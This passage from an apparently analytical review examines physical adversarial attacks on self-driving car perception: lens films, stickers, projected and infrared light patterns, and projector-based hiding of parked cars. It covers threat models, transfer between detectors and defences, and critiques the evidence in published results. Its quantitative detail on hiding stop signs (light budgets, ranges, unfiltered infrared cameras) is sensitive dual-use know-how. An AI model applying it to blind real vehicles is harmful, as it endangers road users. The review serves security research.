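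The attacker in this study needs no knowledge of the detection model but cannot choose which objects go undetected. A fall in average accuracy also does not measure how often a particular parked car would be missed at a real system's threshold.

The interference changes the model's input, so it meets NIST's broad definition of evasion. But it does not alter the scene or the light reaching the sensor, so it is not a physical evasion attack in the narrower sense, and its damage is closer to that of jamming. It also shows that an attacker with a device close to the camera can alter data after the sensor has captured it, without the complete access to the system that Modas and colleagues assumed.

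### Touching the sensors

*The Translucent Patch* (Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues, 2021) assumes an attacker with direct access to the camera lens, perhaps through the supply chain, who covers the lens with a transparent film printed with eight blurry coloured ovals. The researchers had full knowledge of the detector, YOLOv5, and chose the ovals' positions, sizes, shapes and colours to hide every stop sign while leaving the detection of other objects as intact as possible.

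The physical test used a web camera with the film on it, pointed at a computer screen playing driving videos. For comparison, the test also used a film of randomly placed and coloured ovals, and plain coloured films.

| Film on the lens | Stop signs missed | Other objects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Computed pattern | 42.3% | 21.5% |
| Random ovals | 20.6% | 19.3% |
| Plain red | 93.3% | 82.7% |
| Plain cyan | 98.9% | 81.6% |

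The film of random ovals hid 20.6% of stop signs and the computed film hid about twice as many, so about half of the computed film's effect on stop signs could come from having any film of this kind on the lens. The rest is specific to stop signs, since the computed film hid hardly any more of the other objects than the random one did. In most scenes the detector found the sign, but very late. That delay could matter more to a moving car than the overall rate suggests, although filming a screen does not test how the car would respond.

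The film changes the light that reaches the sensor, so the attack fits the definition of physical evasion. But Shen and colleagues class translucent films as sensor attacks because they alter the camera rather than the driving environment. The plain films are closer to blinding, and Zolfi and colleagues compare them to blocking the lens completely. Software that monitors the camera would have a good chance of detecting that most objects had vanished.

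*Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (Laskov, 2026) describes the newer Perspective-Shift Attack, which extends this kind of access to lidar. Researchers from Munich presented the attack at the VehicleSec conference in August 2026. The attacker has to put a specific tape over the lidar or the camera. Laskov notes that both sensors are accessible from outside the car and that owners seldom check them for tape. A taxi fleet whose staff cleaned the sensors every day would be a harder target. If the tape blocked the light, the attack would be a form of blinding rather than evasion. The attack's name suggests that the tape shifts the sensor's view instead, which would be closer to evasion, though an object that appears in the wrong place is not necessarily hidden.

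Attacks that require more physical access do not always put the attacker at risk of being caught for longer. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* stresses that tampering with a lens, unlike shining light into it, does not require anyone to be present when the attack takes effect. The table compares the attacks on this point and shows which cars each one affects.

| Attack | What the attacker touches | What must be nearby during the attack | Cars affected |
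|---|---|---|---|
| Board held by a drone | Neither the car nor the target object | The drone | Cars with a vulnerable lidar detector at that spot |
| Stickers on a sign | The sign | Nothing further | Every passing car with a vulnerable model |
| Patch with a sound trigger | The sign, and in one version the car | The sound source | Those the sound reaches |
| Electromagnetic interference | Possibly the car, to place the device | The device, close to the camera | One |
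| Film or tape on a sensor | The sensor | Nothing further | One, wherever it drives |

The location of the attack also affects where a defender should look. A road crew or another car might find stickers at the junction. A film leaves no evidence there, and *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* argues that defenders must then inspect the camera's optics instead of searching the scene.

### How attackers use the model

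An attacker who has the detector's weights can calculate the gradient exactly by working backwards through the network from the confidence score to the patch. A single calculation covers every colour value in the patch. Zolfi and colleagues were able to use this method with ovals instead of a pixel pattern, because each oval's position, size and colour are also numbers that the computer can adjust gradually.

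Without the weights, an attacker can still estimate the gradient if the model returns its confidence scores. They run the detector on the patch p, make a small change of size h in some direction u, and run it again:

slope ≈ [ s(p + hu) − s(p) ] / h.

A negative slope means that the change lowers the score and is worth keeping. The drawback is that this method needs many runs. In their simulations, Zhu and colleagues used patches of 48 by 48 pixels, which contain 6,912 colour values. Testing each value separately would take 6,913 runs, including one on the unaltered patch, for one step of a calculation that needs many. Attackers can reduce the number of runs by changing many values at once or by using a simpler design. The film with eight ovals has only 64 adjustable numbers, eight for each oval.

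Outsiders cannot read the confidence scores of a car in traffic. At best, an attacker might see whether a sign appears on the dashboard display or whether the car brakes, which is much less informative than a score. Thousands of trials are practical on a laptop, but if each trial on a car took a minute, 6,913 trials would take nearly five days. Score-based attacks therefore make most sense for someone who already has the driving software running on their own computer. Among the grey-box attacks in Shen and colleagues' survey, those in eight papers require confidence scores and those in three require detailed knowledge of the sensors, so even grey-box attackers often have information that a passer-by lacks.

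An attacker who has neither the detection model's weights nor its scores can compute the pattern on a surrogate model and rely on it transferring to the victim's. The attacker needs no contact with the victim's software, but cannot be sure the pattern works until a real car drives past. Zhu and colleagues tested how well their hiding patches transferred between three detectors, first in simulation and then on a stop sign outdoors.

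| Patch computed on | Tested on | Success in simulation | Sign missed outdoors (best 150 frames) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Faster R-CNN | 85.8% | 100% |
| Faster R-CNN | YOLO V3 | 43.7% | 98.0% |
| Faster R-CNN | YOLO V5 | 42.8% | 96.7% |
| YOLO V3 | Faster R-CNN | 63.8% | 100% |
| YOLO V3 | YOLO V3 | 98.9% | 100% |
| YOLO V3 | YOLO V5 | 86.2% | 96.0% |
| YOLO V5 | Faster R-CNN | 70.1% | 100% |
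| YOLO V5 | YOLO V3 | 78.6% | 99.3% |
| YOLO V5 | YOLO V5 | 93.8% | 100% |

In simulation, a patch lost part of its effect on an unfamiliar detector, and lost most when it moved from Faster R-CNN to the YOLO detectors, which have a different design. Outdoors, the loss almost disappears, partly because Zhu and colleagues measured success differently. The simulated patches had to hide the object in blurred images and leave it visible in clear ones, whereas the outdoor figures count only the hiding, over the best five seconds. Zhu and colleagues also suggest that a patch stuck on a stop sign destroys features that every detector relies on. If so, much of the apparent transfer may come from covering and blurring the sign rather than from the computed pattern. Testing a meaningless sticker of the same size under the same blur would help separate the two.

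The lens film also transferred between models in digital tests. Zolfi and colleagues computed the film on YOLOv5, where it lowered the average precision for stop signs from 95.2% to 52.7%. Average precision reflects both how many signs a detector finds and how many of its detections are correct. The same film lowered the score from 94.3% to 54.5% on Faster R-CNN and from 81.5% to 57.4% on the older YOLOv2.

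Attacks that make a model give one particular wrong answer are harder to transfer to other models. Zhu and colleagues tested such attacks on image classifiers, computing patches on three related models at once so that they would not depend on the quirks of any one model. The patches succeeded more than 90% of the time on the models used to compute them. On five other classifiers, the average success rate was 38% for one group of patches and 46% for another.

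All the detectors in both studies were trained on COCO, a public dataset of labelled photographs. A carmaker's detector is probably trained on the company's own footage and may have a different design, so attacks probably transfer less well to a commercial car than between public models.

### How common each assumption is

Shen and colleagues' survey gives the clearest figures on the early research. It covers work from 2017 to 2021, mostly from leading conferences, and its percentages correspond to 54 attacks.

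| Feature of the attack | Share | Number of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Alters the driving environment | 63.0% | 34 |
| Interferes with a sensor | 27.8% | 15 |
| Requires internal access to the system | 11.1% | 6 |
| White-box | 66.7% | 36 |
| Grey-box | 24.1% | 13 |
| Black-box | 9.3% | 5 |

The percentages for the three types of access add up to slightly more than 100% because the types can overlap. Half of the attacks changed an object's surface texture, as stickers do. Shen and colleagues think this approach is popular because it is the most direct way to adapt digital attacks to the physical world. This may also help explain why so many physical attacks kept the white-box assumption. All but one of the black-box and grey-box papers came from the last two years of the survey, and Shen and colleagues welcomed them as more practical.

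Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 papers from 2019 to 2025 and found that black-box attacks were largely confined to cameras, while attacks on lidar and radar usually assumed white-box knowledge. They attribute the difference to camera input being easier to manipulate. They do not report overall percentages for the three levels of knowledge, and their period overlaps with the earlier survey's, so it is unclear from the two reviews whether white-box assumptions have become less common. The black-box camera results also need some caution because, as Khan and colleagues note, researchers often test these attacks on existing datasets, and only 15 of the 48 papers include any real-world tests.

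Papers from 2025 and 2026 still differ in how much they assume the attacker knows about the perception model. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* assumes full knowledge, *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* allows a surrogate as an alternative, and Liao and colleagues' attacker needs no knowledge of the model. These examples are too few to show a trend, but white-box access remains a normal assumption, even if some papers limit it to one part of the car.

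For attacks on sensors, knowing the hardware may matter more than knowing the detection model. The *TPatch* attacker obtains a camera like the victim's and measures it. Khan and colleagues propose an attack on combined camera and lidar systems in which the attacker has no access to the model's weights but knows roughly how the two sensors are aligned. They tested it only in simulation. A single white-box, grey-box or black-box label does not describe these requirements well.

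### Should researchers assume white-box knowledge?

One reason Eykholt and colleagues give for assuming white-box access is that defences should withstand powerful attackers, so researchers need to find out what such attackers can do. An attacker with full knowledge can ignore some of it, so their best attack is at least as good as an outsider's. A detector that withstood every possible white-box attack would therefore also withstand attackers who knew less.

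This reasoning applies to the best possible attack, whereas an experiment measures one attack that may be far from the best. Zhu and colleagues, for example, also made patches that caused detectors to report a stop sign where there was none. Outdoors, the patch computed on Faster R-CNN fooled that detector in 64.0% of the best 150 frames. A patch computed on YOLO V3, without using Faster R-CNN's weights, fooled Faster R-CNN in 92.7%. A white-box success rate is therefore evidence of a weakness, but not an upper limit on what outsiders can achieve. If a white-box attack fails, a better one might still succeed.

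Eykholt and colleagues' other reason is that secrecy offers little protection, because an attacker could reverse-engineer a vehicle and closely approximate its model. They cite research on extracting models but did not extract one from a car. The argument still has some force, because every car that runs a detector on board carries a copy of it, an attacker needs to succeed only once, and some driving software, such as Autoware, is public. Cryptographers have long assumed that an opponent knows everything about a system except its secret key, which can be changed after a leak. A detector has no such key, so the manufacturer would have to retrain or replace the model, and a pattern that transfers well might fool the new one too.

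The main objection to white-box results is that they exaggerate what an ordinary outsider can do. Extracting a model from a production car may take skills and equipment that few vandals have, and a software update could make the stolen copy out of date. Moreover, in most of these experiments the researchers have full knowledge of a public detector, not of the one in a car. If a patch hides a sign from YOLO V3 98.9% of the time, that success rate applies only to cars that run exactly that model. The drop in success in Zhu and colleagues' simulated transfer tests gives some idea of how far the rate could fall against a different model.

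Engineers testing a defence have good reason to make the white-box assumption that the attacker knows the model fully, because a defence that depends on the attacker's ignorance may fail as soon as the model leaks. But success rates from white-box experiments do not show how dangerous the attacks are in traffic, even though some papers present them that way. Estimating how many cars a pattern could affect requires tests on models that the attacker has never seen, preferably with different training data.

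The objection also assumes that an outsider needs to know the model to attack it successfully, which is not always true. In Zolfi and colleagues' test, a plain red film, which anyone could make without knowledge of the detector, hid more than twice as many stop signs as the computed film. Full knowledge of YOLOv5 made the attack more selective. The detector still found most other objects, so the car was less likely to register a fault.

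## Line of sight, distance and light

An attacker can direct light at a sign or a car without touching either. The important requirements are then what the attacker's equipment must have a clear view of, from how far away and for how long. Papers often call such attacks "remote", but the word covers very different situations. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack as remote if the attacker never touches the victim vehicle. That definition includes stickers on a stop sign, as well as the paper's own attack, which requires somebody to mount a device at the sign.

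### Three lines of sight

The line from the victim's camera to the target object matters in every hiding attack, because a car with no view of the sign would miss it without anyone's help. The attacker has little control over this line. *VIPA* (2026), which studies projected patterns, describes the camera's image as

image = C( L(x), s, v ).

Here x is the pattern sent to the projector, L(x) is the light that leaves it, s is the scene, v is the camera's viewpoint and C is the camera's recording process. The attacker chooses x but not v. At 50 km/h, a car takes just over three seconds to go from 60 metres to 15 metres from the sign, and the pattern has to work for most of that time.

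A projector or lamp also needs a clear line of sight to the target object throughout the attack. If the target is a road sign, the attacker can aim once and leave the equipment in place, because the sign does not move. However, the sign faces approaching traffic, so the light has to come from that side, and a passing lorry can block it.

Some attacks instead shine light straight into the victim's camera, which requires a clear line of sight from the equipment to the camera. Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Reflections*, argue that this is much harder because the attacker must keep aiming accurately at a small target that moves and vibrates. Suppose the equipment stands 5 metres to the side of the car's path. As the car approaches from 60 metres to 6 metres at 50 km/h, the equipment must turn about 35 degrees in four seconds while staying aimed at the lens. Aiming a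 laser at a moving car's lidar poses the same problem.

| Attack | Attacker's equipment to target object | Attacker's equipment to victim's sensor | Victim's camera to target object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers on a sign | Only while attaching them | Not needed | During the approach |
| Light projected onto a sign | During the approach | Not needed | During the approach |
| Light-emitting display mounted at a sign | Only while mounting it | Not needed | During the approach |
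| Light shone into the camera to hide an object | Not needed | During the approach, following the car | During the approach |
| Film on the lens | Not needed | Contact beforehand | During the approach |

Some light attacks don't require the attacker to supply the light. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) distinguishes attacks that bring their own light, such as a projector or laser, from those that manipulate ambient light through shadows or reflections. *WIP* (2024), a work-in-progress paper, proposes patches of retroreflective material, which sends light back towards its source. At night the victim's headlights can supply the light, so the attacker can leave once the patch is on the sign.

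An attacker who wants the light on for only one car also has to know when that car is coming. A lookout further up the road could report this without aiming anything.

### A projected pattern on a stop sign

The best-documented attack with visible light is SLAP, short for "short-lived adversarial perturbations" (Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues, 2021). The attacker points a projector at a stop sign to make cars miss it. The attacker needs a position with a view of the sign but never has to touch it. In the main experiments, the attacker also has full knowledge of the detection model.

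Projected light is harder to design with than ink, because the colour that reaches the camera depends on the surface underneath. A simplified account for one colour channel is

camera value ≈ g × r × (A + P),

where A is the ambient light in that colour, P is the projected light, r is the fraction that the surface reflects and g depends on the camera's exposure. The red part of a stop sign reflects little blue or green, so blue light barely shows there, while the white letters can turn blue. A projector can only add light. A sticker can make part of a sign black, but a projector can make it look darker only by brightening its surroundings enough for the camera to reduce its exposure.

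Lovisotto and colleagues measured this relationship instead of calculating it from the physics. They projected 27 plain colours onto the sign in turn, filmed the results, and recorded the colour the camera captured for each combination of surface and projected colour. They then trained a small neural network to predict the captured colour from the other two. Its average error was at most about 2% of the colour range.

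The network also lets the computer work backwards from the detector's score, through the predicted camera colours, to the projected pattern. The rest of the method is expectation over transformation, with random changes of background, angle, size and brightness. The pattern is a coarse grid of coloured squares because fine detail would be lost at a distance. Biton and colleagues learn a patch on the real object with a projector and a camera, but Lovisotto and colleagues compute the whole pattern in simulation after measuring the colours. They measured the colours with a webcam and tested the attack on a phone, so the attacker apparently does not need the victim's exact camera.

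For the indoor tests, the researchers put an ordinary office projector 2 metres from a real stop sign 60 centimetres across. At full white, it cast about 800 lux on the sign. They filmed from 1 to 12 metres away and up to 30 degrees to either side, at five levels of room light, and computed a new pattern to project for each light level and model. The models were two detectors, YOLOv3 and Mask R-CNN, and the two sign classifiers from Eykholt and colleagues' sticker experiment, one trained on American signs and one on German signs.

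| Room light on the sign | YOLOv3 | Mask R-CNN | German-sign classifier | American-sign classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 lux | 100% | 97.1% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 180 lux | 99.9% | 91.0% | 85.7% | 100% |
| 300 lux | 96.5% | 14.0% | 48.0% | 100% |
| 440 lux | 49.5% | 3.3% | 43.7% | 97.4% |
| 600 lux | 17.8% | 0.4% | 7.2% | 57.5% |

The figures are the share of frames in which the model failed to report a stop sign. In dim light the attack worked almost everywhere in the tested area, though less well against Mask R-CNN at short range. Its success against Mask R-CNN fell sharply between 180 and 300 lux, while against YOLOv3 it kept working until somewhere above 300 lux. Mask R-CNN sometimes recognised the sign from its eight-sided outline alone, which projected colours don't change. But it takes about 300 milliseconds per image, compared with 22 for YOLOv3, so a carmaker could not simply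 replace YOLOv3 with it.

Lovisotto and colleagues counted a sign as hidden if it scored below 0.4 on YOLOv3 or 0.6 on Mask R-CNN. These confidence thresholds somewhat favored the attacker, so the success rates could be lower for a car with a threshold of 0.25.

#### The drive

Lovisotto and colleagues then tried the attack on a private road shortly before sunset, in roughly 120 lux of ambient light, with the projector again about 2 metres from the sign. A phone inside a car filmed the sign as the car approached at 10 to 15 km/h with its headlights on. The team reused the patterns computed indoors for 120 lux without measuring the colours again. Both classifiers failed in every frame, and both detectors failed in over 77% of frames.

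This is good evidence that the patterns still work in a different setting, and an attacker could prepare a set of them for different light levels. However, the drive covered only the stretch from 18 metres to about 7 metres, where the sign left the camera's view. Most of that stretch is within the braking distance of a car at 30 mph, and the drive does not show whether the projection would have kept the sign hidden from 60 metres to 18.

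#### Other models

Lovisotto and colleagues tested whether the patterns transferred to a system they could not inspect by sending video frames to Google Vision, a commercial image-recognition service. At 120 lux, Google Vision missed the sign in every frame tested, whether the patterns had been computed on YOLOv3 or Mask R-CNN. At 300 lux, it missed the sign in 72.3% of frames with the YOLOv3 pattern and 65.9% with the Mask R-CNN pattern. At 600 lux, those rates fell to 23.7% and 16.7%.

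Google Vision missed most ordinary stop signs more than 6 metres away, so the test used only closer frames. Some of the remaining misses were probably ordinary errors too. At 600 lux, the Mask R-CNN pattern hid the sign from Mask R-CNN itself in only 0.4% of frames, so it is unlikely to have caused all of Google Vision's 16.7%. Ordinary errors are a much less plausible explanation for the 120-lux result, but that result comes from a general image service rather than a car's detector.

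How well the patterns transferred between models in the study depended heavily on light and the type of model. At 120 lux, the pattern computed on YOLOv3 hid the sign from Mask R-CNN in 73.4% of frames, but at 300 lux it did so in only 3.6%. Patterns computed on the detectors never fooled the German-sign classifier at 120 lux.

#### Defences

The study tested three defences, all on the two classifiers. SentiNet searches an image for a small area that has an unusually large influence on the output, as a sticker typically does. The projection covers the whole sign, and SentiNet failed to detect it in 93% to 100% of the test frames. Randomly resizing and padding the image made almost no difference at 120 lux. In brighter light it made the classifiers worse at recognising the sign, which raised the German-sign classifier's failure rate at 600 lux by 39 percentage points.

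Adversarial training looked far better. At 120 lux, it cut the attack's success rate from 99.96% to 20.2% on the German-sign classifier and from 100% to 0.06% on the American one, while lowering ordinary accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Lovisotto and colleagues conclude that it can stop most of the attacks, but caution that they did not test an attacker who adapts to it.

Results in the paper's appendix weaken that conclusion. When both classifiers were retrained from scratch without any attacked images, the projections succeeded in 0.0% of frames at every light level. The patterns were specific to the old weights, so new weights alone were enough to defeat them. The experiment therefore cannot separate the benefit of adversarial training from the benefit of retraining. Separating them would require computing new projections for each retrained model. The results more clearly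 suggest that an attacker with an exact copy of a classifier may have little power over a retrained version.

### A light budget

The fall in success as the room gets brighter has a simple physical cause. A projector's total output, measured in lumens, stays the same wherever it stands, but the light spreads over a larger area as the distance grows. With the same lens, doubling the distance doubles both the width and the height of the beam, so each part of the sign receives a quarter of the light. Starting from the 800 lux measured at 2 metres, the light on the sign from d metres away is

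E = 800 × (2 / d)² lux.

This gives 128 lux from 5 metres and 32 lux from 10 metres. Lovisotto and colleagues put daylight at about 40 lux at sunrise or sunset under cloud, 400 lux at the same hours under a clear sky, and 18,000 lux on a sunny day. The table shows how many times brighter a fully lit part of the sign would be than an unlit part.

| Ambient light on the sign | Projector at 2 m (800 lux) | Same lens at 10 m (32 lux) |
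|---|---|---|
| 40 lux (overcast sunset) | 21 times | 1.8 times |
| 120 lux (the drive) | 7.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 600 lux (brightest indoor test) | 2.3 times | 1.05 times |
| 18,000 lux (sunny day) | 1.04 times | 1.002 times |

These ratios are the projector's maximums, because they are for plain white light and a coloured pattern gives a lower ratio. At 300 lux, where the attack still worked on YOLOv3 but mostly failed on Mask R-CNN, the ratio was 3.7. To reach that ratio on a sunny day, the attacker would need to project about 48,000 lux onto the sign. That is 60 times what the office projector delivered from 2 metres, and 1,500 times what it would deliver from 10 metres.

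A long-throw lens keeps the beam narrower, so more of the light lands on the sign. Lovisotto and colleagues calculated that a 5,000-lumen projector with such a lens could put 800 lux on a stop sign from 7.5 metres away, and a 12,000-lumen model from 13 metres. They did not test either setup. At dusk, the lens would let the attacker stand across a road instead of right beside the sign. But the beam still spreads, so moving the stronger projector from 13 metres to 26 would leave only 200 lux. The lens doesn't help at midday, when 800 lux brightens the sign by about 4%.

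At night, the victim's headlights also light the sign and can weaken the effect of a projected attack. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, 2025) reports that European rules allow dipped headlights to cast at most about 22 lux on a sign 2 metres high and 9 metres away. That is negligible beside 800 lux of projected light, and Lovisotto and colleagues found no effect from headlights in their drive, but it would matter if the projector were 10 metres away and only 32 lux reached the sign. Road signs are also retroreflective, so they return much of the headlight beam to the car, and its camera would record the sign as brighter than 22 lux suggests. A weak projector's range is therefore still limited in the dark.

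### Near-infrared light

People at the roadside can see a projected pattern but not near-infrared light, which has wavelengths just beyond red. Ordinary camera sensors respond to near-infrared, so most consumer cameras have a filter that blocks it to keep colours accurate. Some car cameras lack this filter so that they gather more light at night, and infrared light appears in their images as purple, magenta or orange.

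Earlier infrared attacks on cars shone light directly into the camera lens. In 2024, Sato and colleagues showed that an attacker could instead put a single circular infrared laser spot on a sign and let the reflection reach the car. A laser beam spreads very little, so it dims much less with distance than a projector's light does. With one classifier and a speed limit sign, the attack worked every time up to 25 metres from the sign and never beyond that.

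Sato and colleagues drove towards the signs at up to 13 km/h from 12 metres away, and the classifiers misread them in at least 80% of frames by day and 85% by night. The daytime tests took place at about 980 lux with the laser only 1.5 metres from the sign, half the distance used at night. The researchers expected the attack to fail in strong sunshine unless they raised the laser's power to a level hazardous to people nearby.

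The attack's success depended on the camera's position. For one classifier, it worked every time with the camera 3 to 6 metres from the sign and 1 metre to the side, but never at 1.5 metres to the side. A laser spot computed for YOLOv3 at 6 metres worked every time at that distance but never at 4, 5 or 7 metres. Other detectors did worse, and Faster R-CNN failed at all four distances. The driving results came from classifiers working on cropped images of the sign, so they provide little evidence of whether a laser spot would keep a sign hidden from a detector such as YOLOv3.

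#### A lamp and a printed film

Zimmer and colleagues replaced the laser with an infrared lamp shining through a transparent film. Dark squares printed on the film block some of the light and leave a pattern on the sign. The pattern can have many more shapes than a laser spot, so they could try to cause particular wrong labels as well as hide the sign. Their attacker does not know the model's weights but can read its confidence scores, for instance through a debug interface.

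The lamp stood 2 metres from the sign. The camera, which had no infrared filter, was 4 to 9 metres away along the road and 1.5 to 2.5 metres to the side, at viewing angles of 10 to 27 degrees. Ambient light averaged 1,000 lux both in a basement and in an outdoor car park. For the moving tests, a car drove past the sign from 30 metres away.

| Aim of the attack | Outdoors, stationary | 10 km/h | 30 km/h |
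|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the sign from a detector | 100% | 79.8% | 85.7% |
| Make a stop sign read as a speed limit | 100% | 96.3% | 84.5% |
| Make a speed limit read as a lower one | 90% | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Make a speed limit read as a higher one | 80% | 93.7% | 90.0% |
| Make a sign read as any other sign | 100% | 84.8% | 84.4% |

The stationary figures are the share of ten patterns that worked, and the moving figures are the share of video frames in which the patterns worked, so the columns are not directly comparable. Hiding the sign worked for about 95% of patterns, averaged across the stationary camera positions. During the drives, the detector still found the sign in 14% to 20% of frames. If those frames were consecutive, a tracker could have picked up the sign, but their spacing can't be determined from an average over the whole drive.

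In simulation, hiding patterns transferred unusually well between detectors. Patterns computed on YOLOv8 worked on Faster R-CNN 93.7% of the time, and the reverse rate was 93.4%, even though the two detectors were trained on different road-sign datasets. This is stronger evidence of transfer than tests in which every model shares the same training data. However, these results come from digital images with a simulated ambient light of 10 lux, the easiest setting for the attacker.

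The lamp succeeded at 1,000 lux and the SLAP projector mostly failed at 600, but this does not necessarily mean that the lamp copes with much brighter surroundings, because lux measures light as the human eye responds to it and leaves out infrared. Sunlight contains a great deal of near-infrared light and LED light contains very little, so 1,000 lux in a basement and 1,000 lux outdoors can be different conditions for this attack. Zimmer and colleagues' lamp produced clear patterns at up to 1,100 lux, and a weaker one worked only up to 300. A sunny day is more than sixteen times brighter than 1,100 lux.

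#### A display at the sign

Kühr and colleagues mount a small spinning infrared display in front of the sign instead of using a projector. The attacker needs access to the sign once and can then switch the display on remotely. They aimed to make models misread the sign, and tested 12 models at distances of 5 to 20 metres.

With one of the patterns, a full circle of light, on a stop sign, the detector YOLO11 failed to recognise the sign in every frame at 15 and 20 metres, in 44% of frames at 10 metres and in none at 5 metres. Faster R-CNN found the sign at every distance. A car using YOLO11 would eventually recognise the sign, but at 30 mph it would by then have passed the point where it had to brake. In five drives at up to 10 km/h in an indoor car park, with a smaller display on a speed limit sign, classifiers failed in 23% to 98% of frames, depending on the model and the run.

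The display cannot work in bright daylight because the camera's exposure time is too short. The lights trace the pattern as they spin, so the camera must keep its shutter open for at least one full turn to record all of it. In Lovisotto and colleagues' tests, the camera's exposure fell from 33 milliseconds at 120 lux to 9 milliseconds at 600 lux. A display would have to turn 30 times a second at 120 lux and 111 times a second at 600 lux to complete a turn in that time.

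#### The infrared filter

All three infrared attacks depend on the victim's camera having no infrared filter. Kühr and colleagues tested this by filming the same display with the same type of sensor, with and without a filter. Two classifiers misclassified the sign in every image taken without the filter and in none taken with it.

The number of exposed cars is much less certain. Sato and colleagues say that manufacturers seldom disclose whether their cameras have infrared filters, but that to the best of their knowledge the Tesla Model 3's cameras have none. Zimmer and colleagues say the same of most modern vehicles and name Mobileye and Mercedes among the companies that choose infrared-sensitive cameras. They reported their findings to those companies and to Tesla, but they tested separate camera modules and publicly available models, not a production car.

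Zimmer and colleagues reject filters as a general remedy because they cost money and make cameras worse at night, including at finding lane markings. They instead propose software that counts the separate shapes on a sign, since the projected squares add many. It cut the attack's success rate to about 2% in stationary images but only to 25% from a moving car. A manufacturer therefore has to weigh the filter's nearly complete protection from one kind of attack against poorer vision on every dark road. The filter also wouldn't stop attacks that use visible light. Kühr and colleagues built a visible version of their display, whose blue, cyan and magenta circles caused a misreading in every test from 5 to 20 metres.

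Sato and colleagues stress that people cannot respond to an attack they cannot see. A supervising driver cannot see the infrared pattern, but can still see the stop sign and brake if the car does not. The invisibility therefore helps the attacker more against a driverless car, which has no driver to intervene, because a passer-by would see nothing wrong with the sign.

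## Hiding parked cars and road signs with projected light

Biton and colleagues propose using their method, PAPLA (Physical-domain Adversarial Patch Learning Augmentation), to hide parked cars as well as road signs. PAPLA learns a patch on the real object. It projects a patch, photographs the result, adjusts the patch and repeats.

### What the attacker needs

In the stated threat model, the attacker wants to hide a stationary object with a surface suitable for projection from a detector. The attacker can reach a place with a clear view of the object and sets up a projector and a camera there, without touching the object or the victim vehicle.

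The camera is what sets this attacker apart from the one in SLAP. One round of the process is

xₖ = photograph of the object under patch pₖ

pₖ₊₁ = U(pₖ, xₖ),

where pₖ is the patch after k rounds and U is the rule by which an existing digital attack improves a patch. Biton and colleagues borrowed two such rules. DPatch changes the patch's colours directly. NAP, short for Naturalistic Adversarial Patch, searches among the pictures that an image generator can produce, so that the patch looks less like noise.

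Each photograph already includes the effects of the surface, the lens and the ambient light, so the attacker does not have to predict them, but they do have to learn the pattern at the scene. DPatch's default settings allow up to 1,000 rounds, which at one round a second would mean projecting changing coloured light onto a parked car for about 17 minutes.

Parked cars and road signs suit this attacker because they stay still and have broad painted surfaces. Moving cars are unsuitable because the projector cannot reshape the patch fast enough to follow them. Pedestrians pose the same problem, and one who stood still long enough would probably notice the light. Even a parked bicycle is unsuitable, because its hollow frame has almost no surface to project onto. Biton and colleagues accept that a printed patch is better for moving or hollow objects.

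The threat model does not specify how much the attacker knows about the victim's detector. The update rule needs a detector, because DPatch and NAP both calculate their changes from a detector's output on the image. The main tests use the same detector to optimize the patch and to evaluate it, which amounts to white-box knowledge. An attacker who does not know which detector the victim vehicle runs would have to optimize the patch on a surrogate and rely on it transferring to the victim's detector.

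The threat model also does not specify where the victim's camera will be. The attacker learns the patch from their own camera's position, but the victim's camera is moving along the traffic lane. If the attacker's camera is 5 metres to the side of the lane, the two cameras view the target from directions about 20 degrees apart when the victim is 14 metres from it.

### Eighty-one runs with a model car

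The largest experiment used DPatch against YOLOv3. The target was a model car 33 centimetres long and 11 high, with a projected patch 4.5 centimetres square. Biton and colleagues tried every combination of three distances, three camera angles, three projectors and three levels of room light, for 81 runs in total. The table shows the median drop in the detector's confidence score across the 27 runs at each setting.

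| Factor | Settings | Median fall in score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from camera to car | 0.5 / 1 / 1.5 m | 0.65% / 15.91% / 76.53% | below 0.001 |
| Camera angle | 0° / −20° / 20° | 45.49% / 10.51% / 6.34% | 0.112 |
| Projector output | 1,800 / 3,000 / 6,000 lumens | 6.74% / 9.18% / 29.60% | 0.091 |
| Room light | 100 / 200 / 400 lux | 12.67% / 10.56% / 8.86% | 0.332 |

The p-value is the probability of differences at least this large if the factor had no effect. At the usual threshold of 0.05, only distance has a statistically significant effect. Biton and colleagues conclude from the last row that the method is robust to varying light, but a high p-value means only that the experiment did not detect an effect. The experiment also covered a narrow range of light levels. A sunny day is 45 times brighter than the brightest setting, and Lovisotto and colleagues found that their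 own projections lost most of their effectiveness between 120 and 600 lux.

The effect of distance is easier to judge at the scale of a real car. A car 4.5 metres long is 13.6 times as long as the model, so it looks the same from 13.6 times as far away. The last column assumes that the model scored 1.0 without a patch.

| Distance from the model | Equivalent distance from a real car | Median fall in score | Score left |
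|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 7 m | 0.65% | 0.99 |
| 1 m | 14 m | 15.91% | 0.84 |
| 1.5 m | 20 m | 76.53% | 0.23 |

At a threshold of 0.25, the typical patch would hide the car from about 20 metres away but stop working at 14. A car travelling at 30 mph covers those 6 metres in less than half a second and needs about 15 metres to brake, so even a brief detection failure there could matter. But the victim would also have had to miss the parked car from 60 metres or more down to 20. The experiment could not test this because the detector could not find the model car beyond 1.5 metres, with or without a patch.

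That cut-off raises a doubt about the result at 1.5 metres, because any disturbance, adversarial or not, may cause a detector to miss an object that it could barely detect before. Lu and colleagues had a similar problem with their printed stop signs in 2017. In a later test, a newer detector, YOLOv11, did not recognise the unaltered model car at all.

At 1.5 metres, the car was not so hard to detect that any sticker would hide it. Biton and colleagues chose that distance for their later tests of the car because its score there was still around 1.0, and a printed patch lowered it only to 0.96. However, a projector adds far more light than a sticker, and some of it spills beyond the patch. The obvious control would be a plain or random patch of the same brightness, but the published comparisons are with the bare object and with digital and printed patches, so they cannot separate the effect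 of the pattern from the effect of the glare.

The model's proportions are another difficulty, because it is three times as long as it is high, like a car seen from the side. A driver approaching a parked car from behind sees its rear, which is less than half as wide as its side and includes a window, lights and a number plate. The laboratory view better matches a car standing across the road.

#### Surface colour

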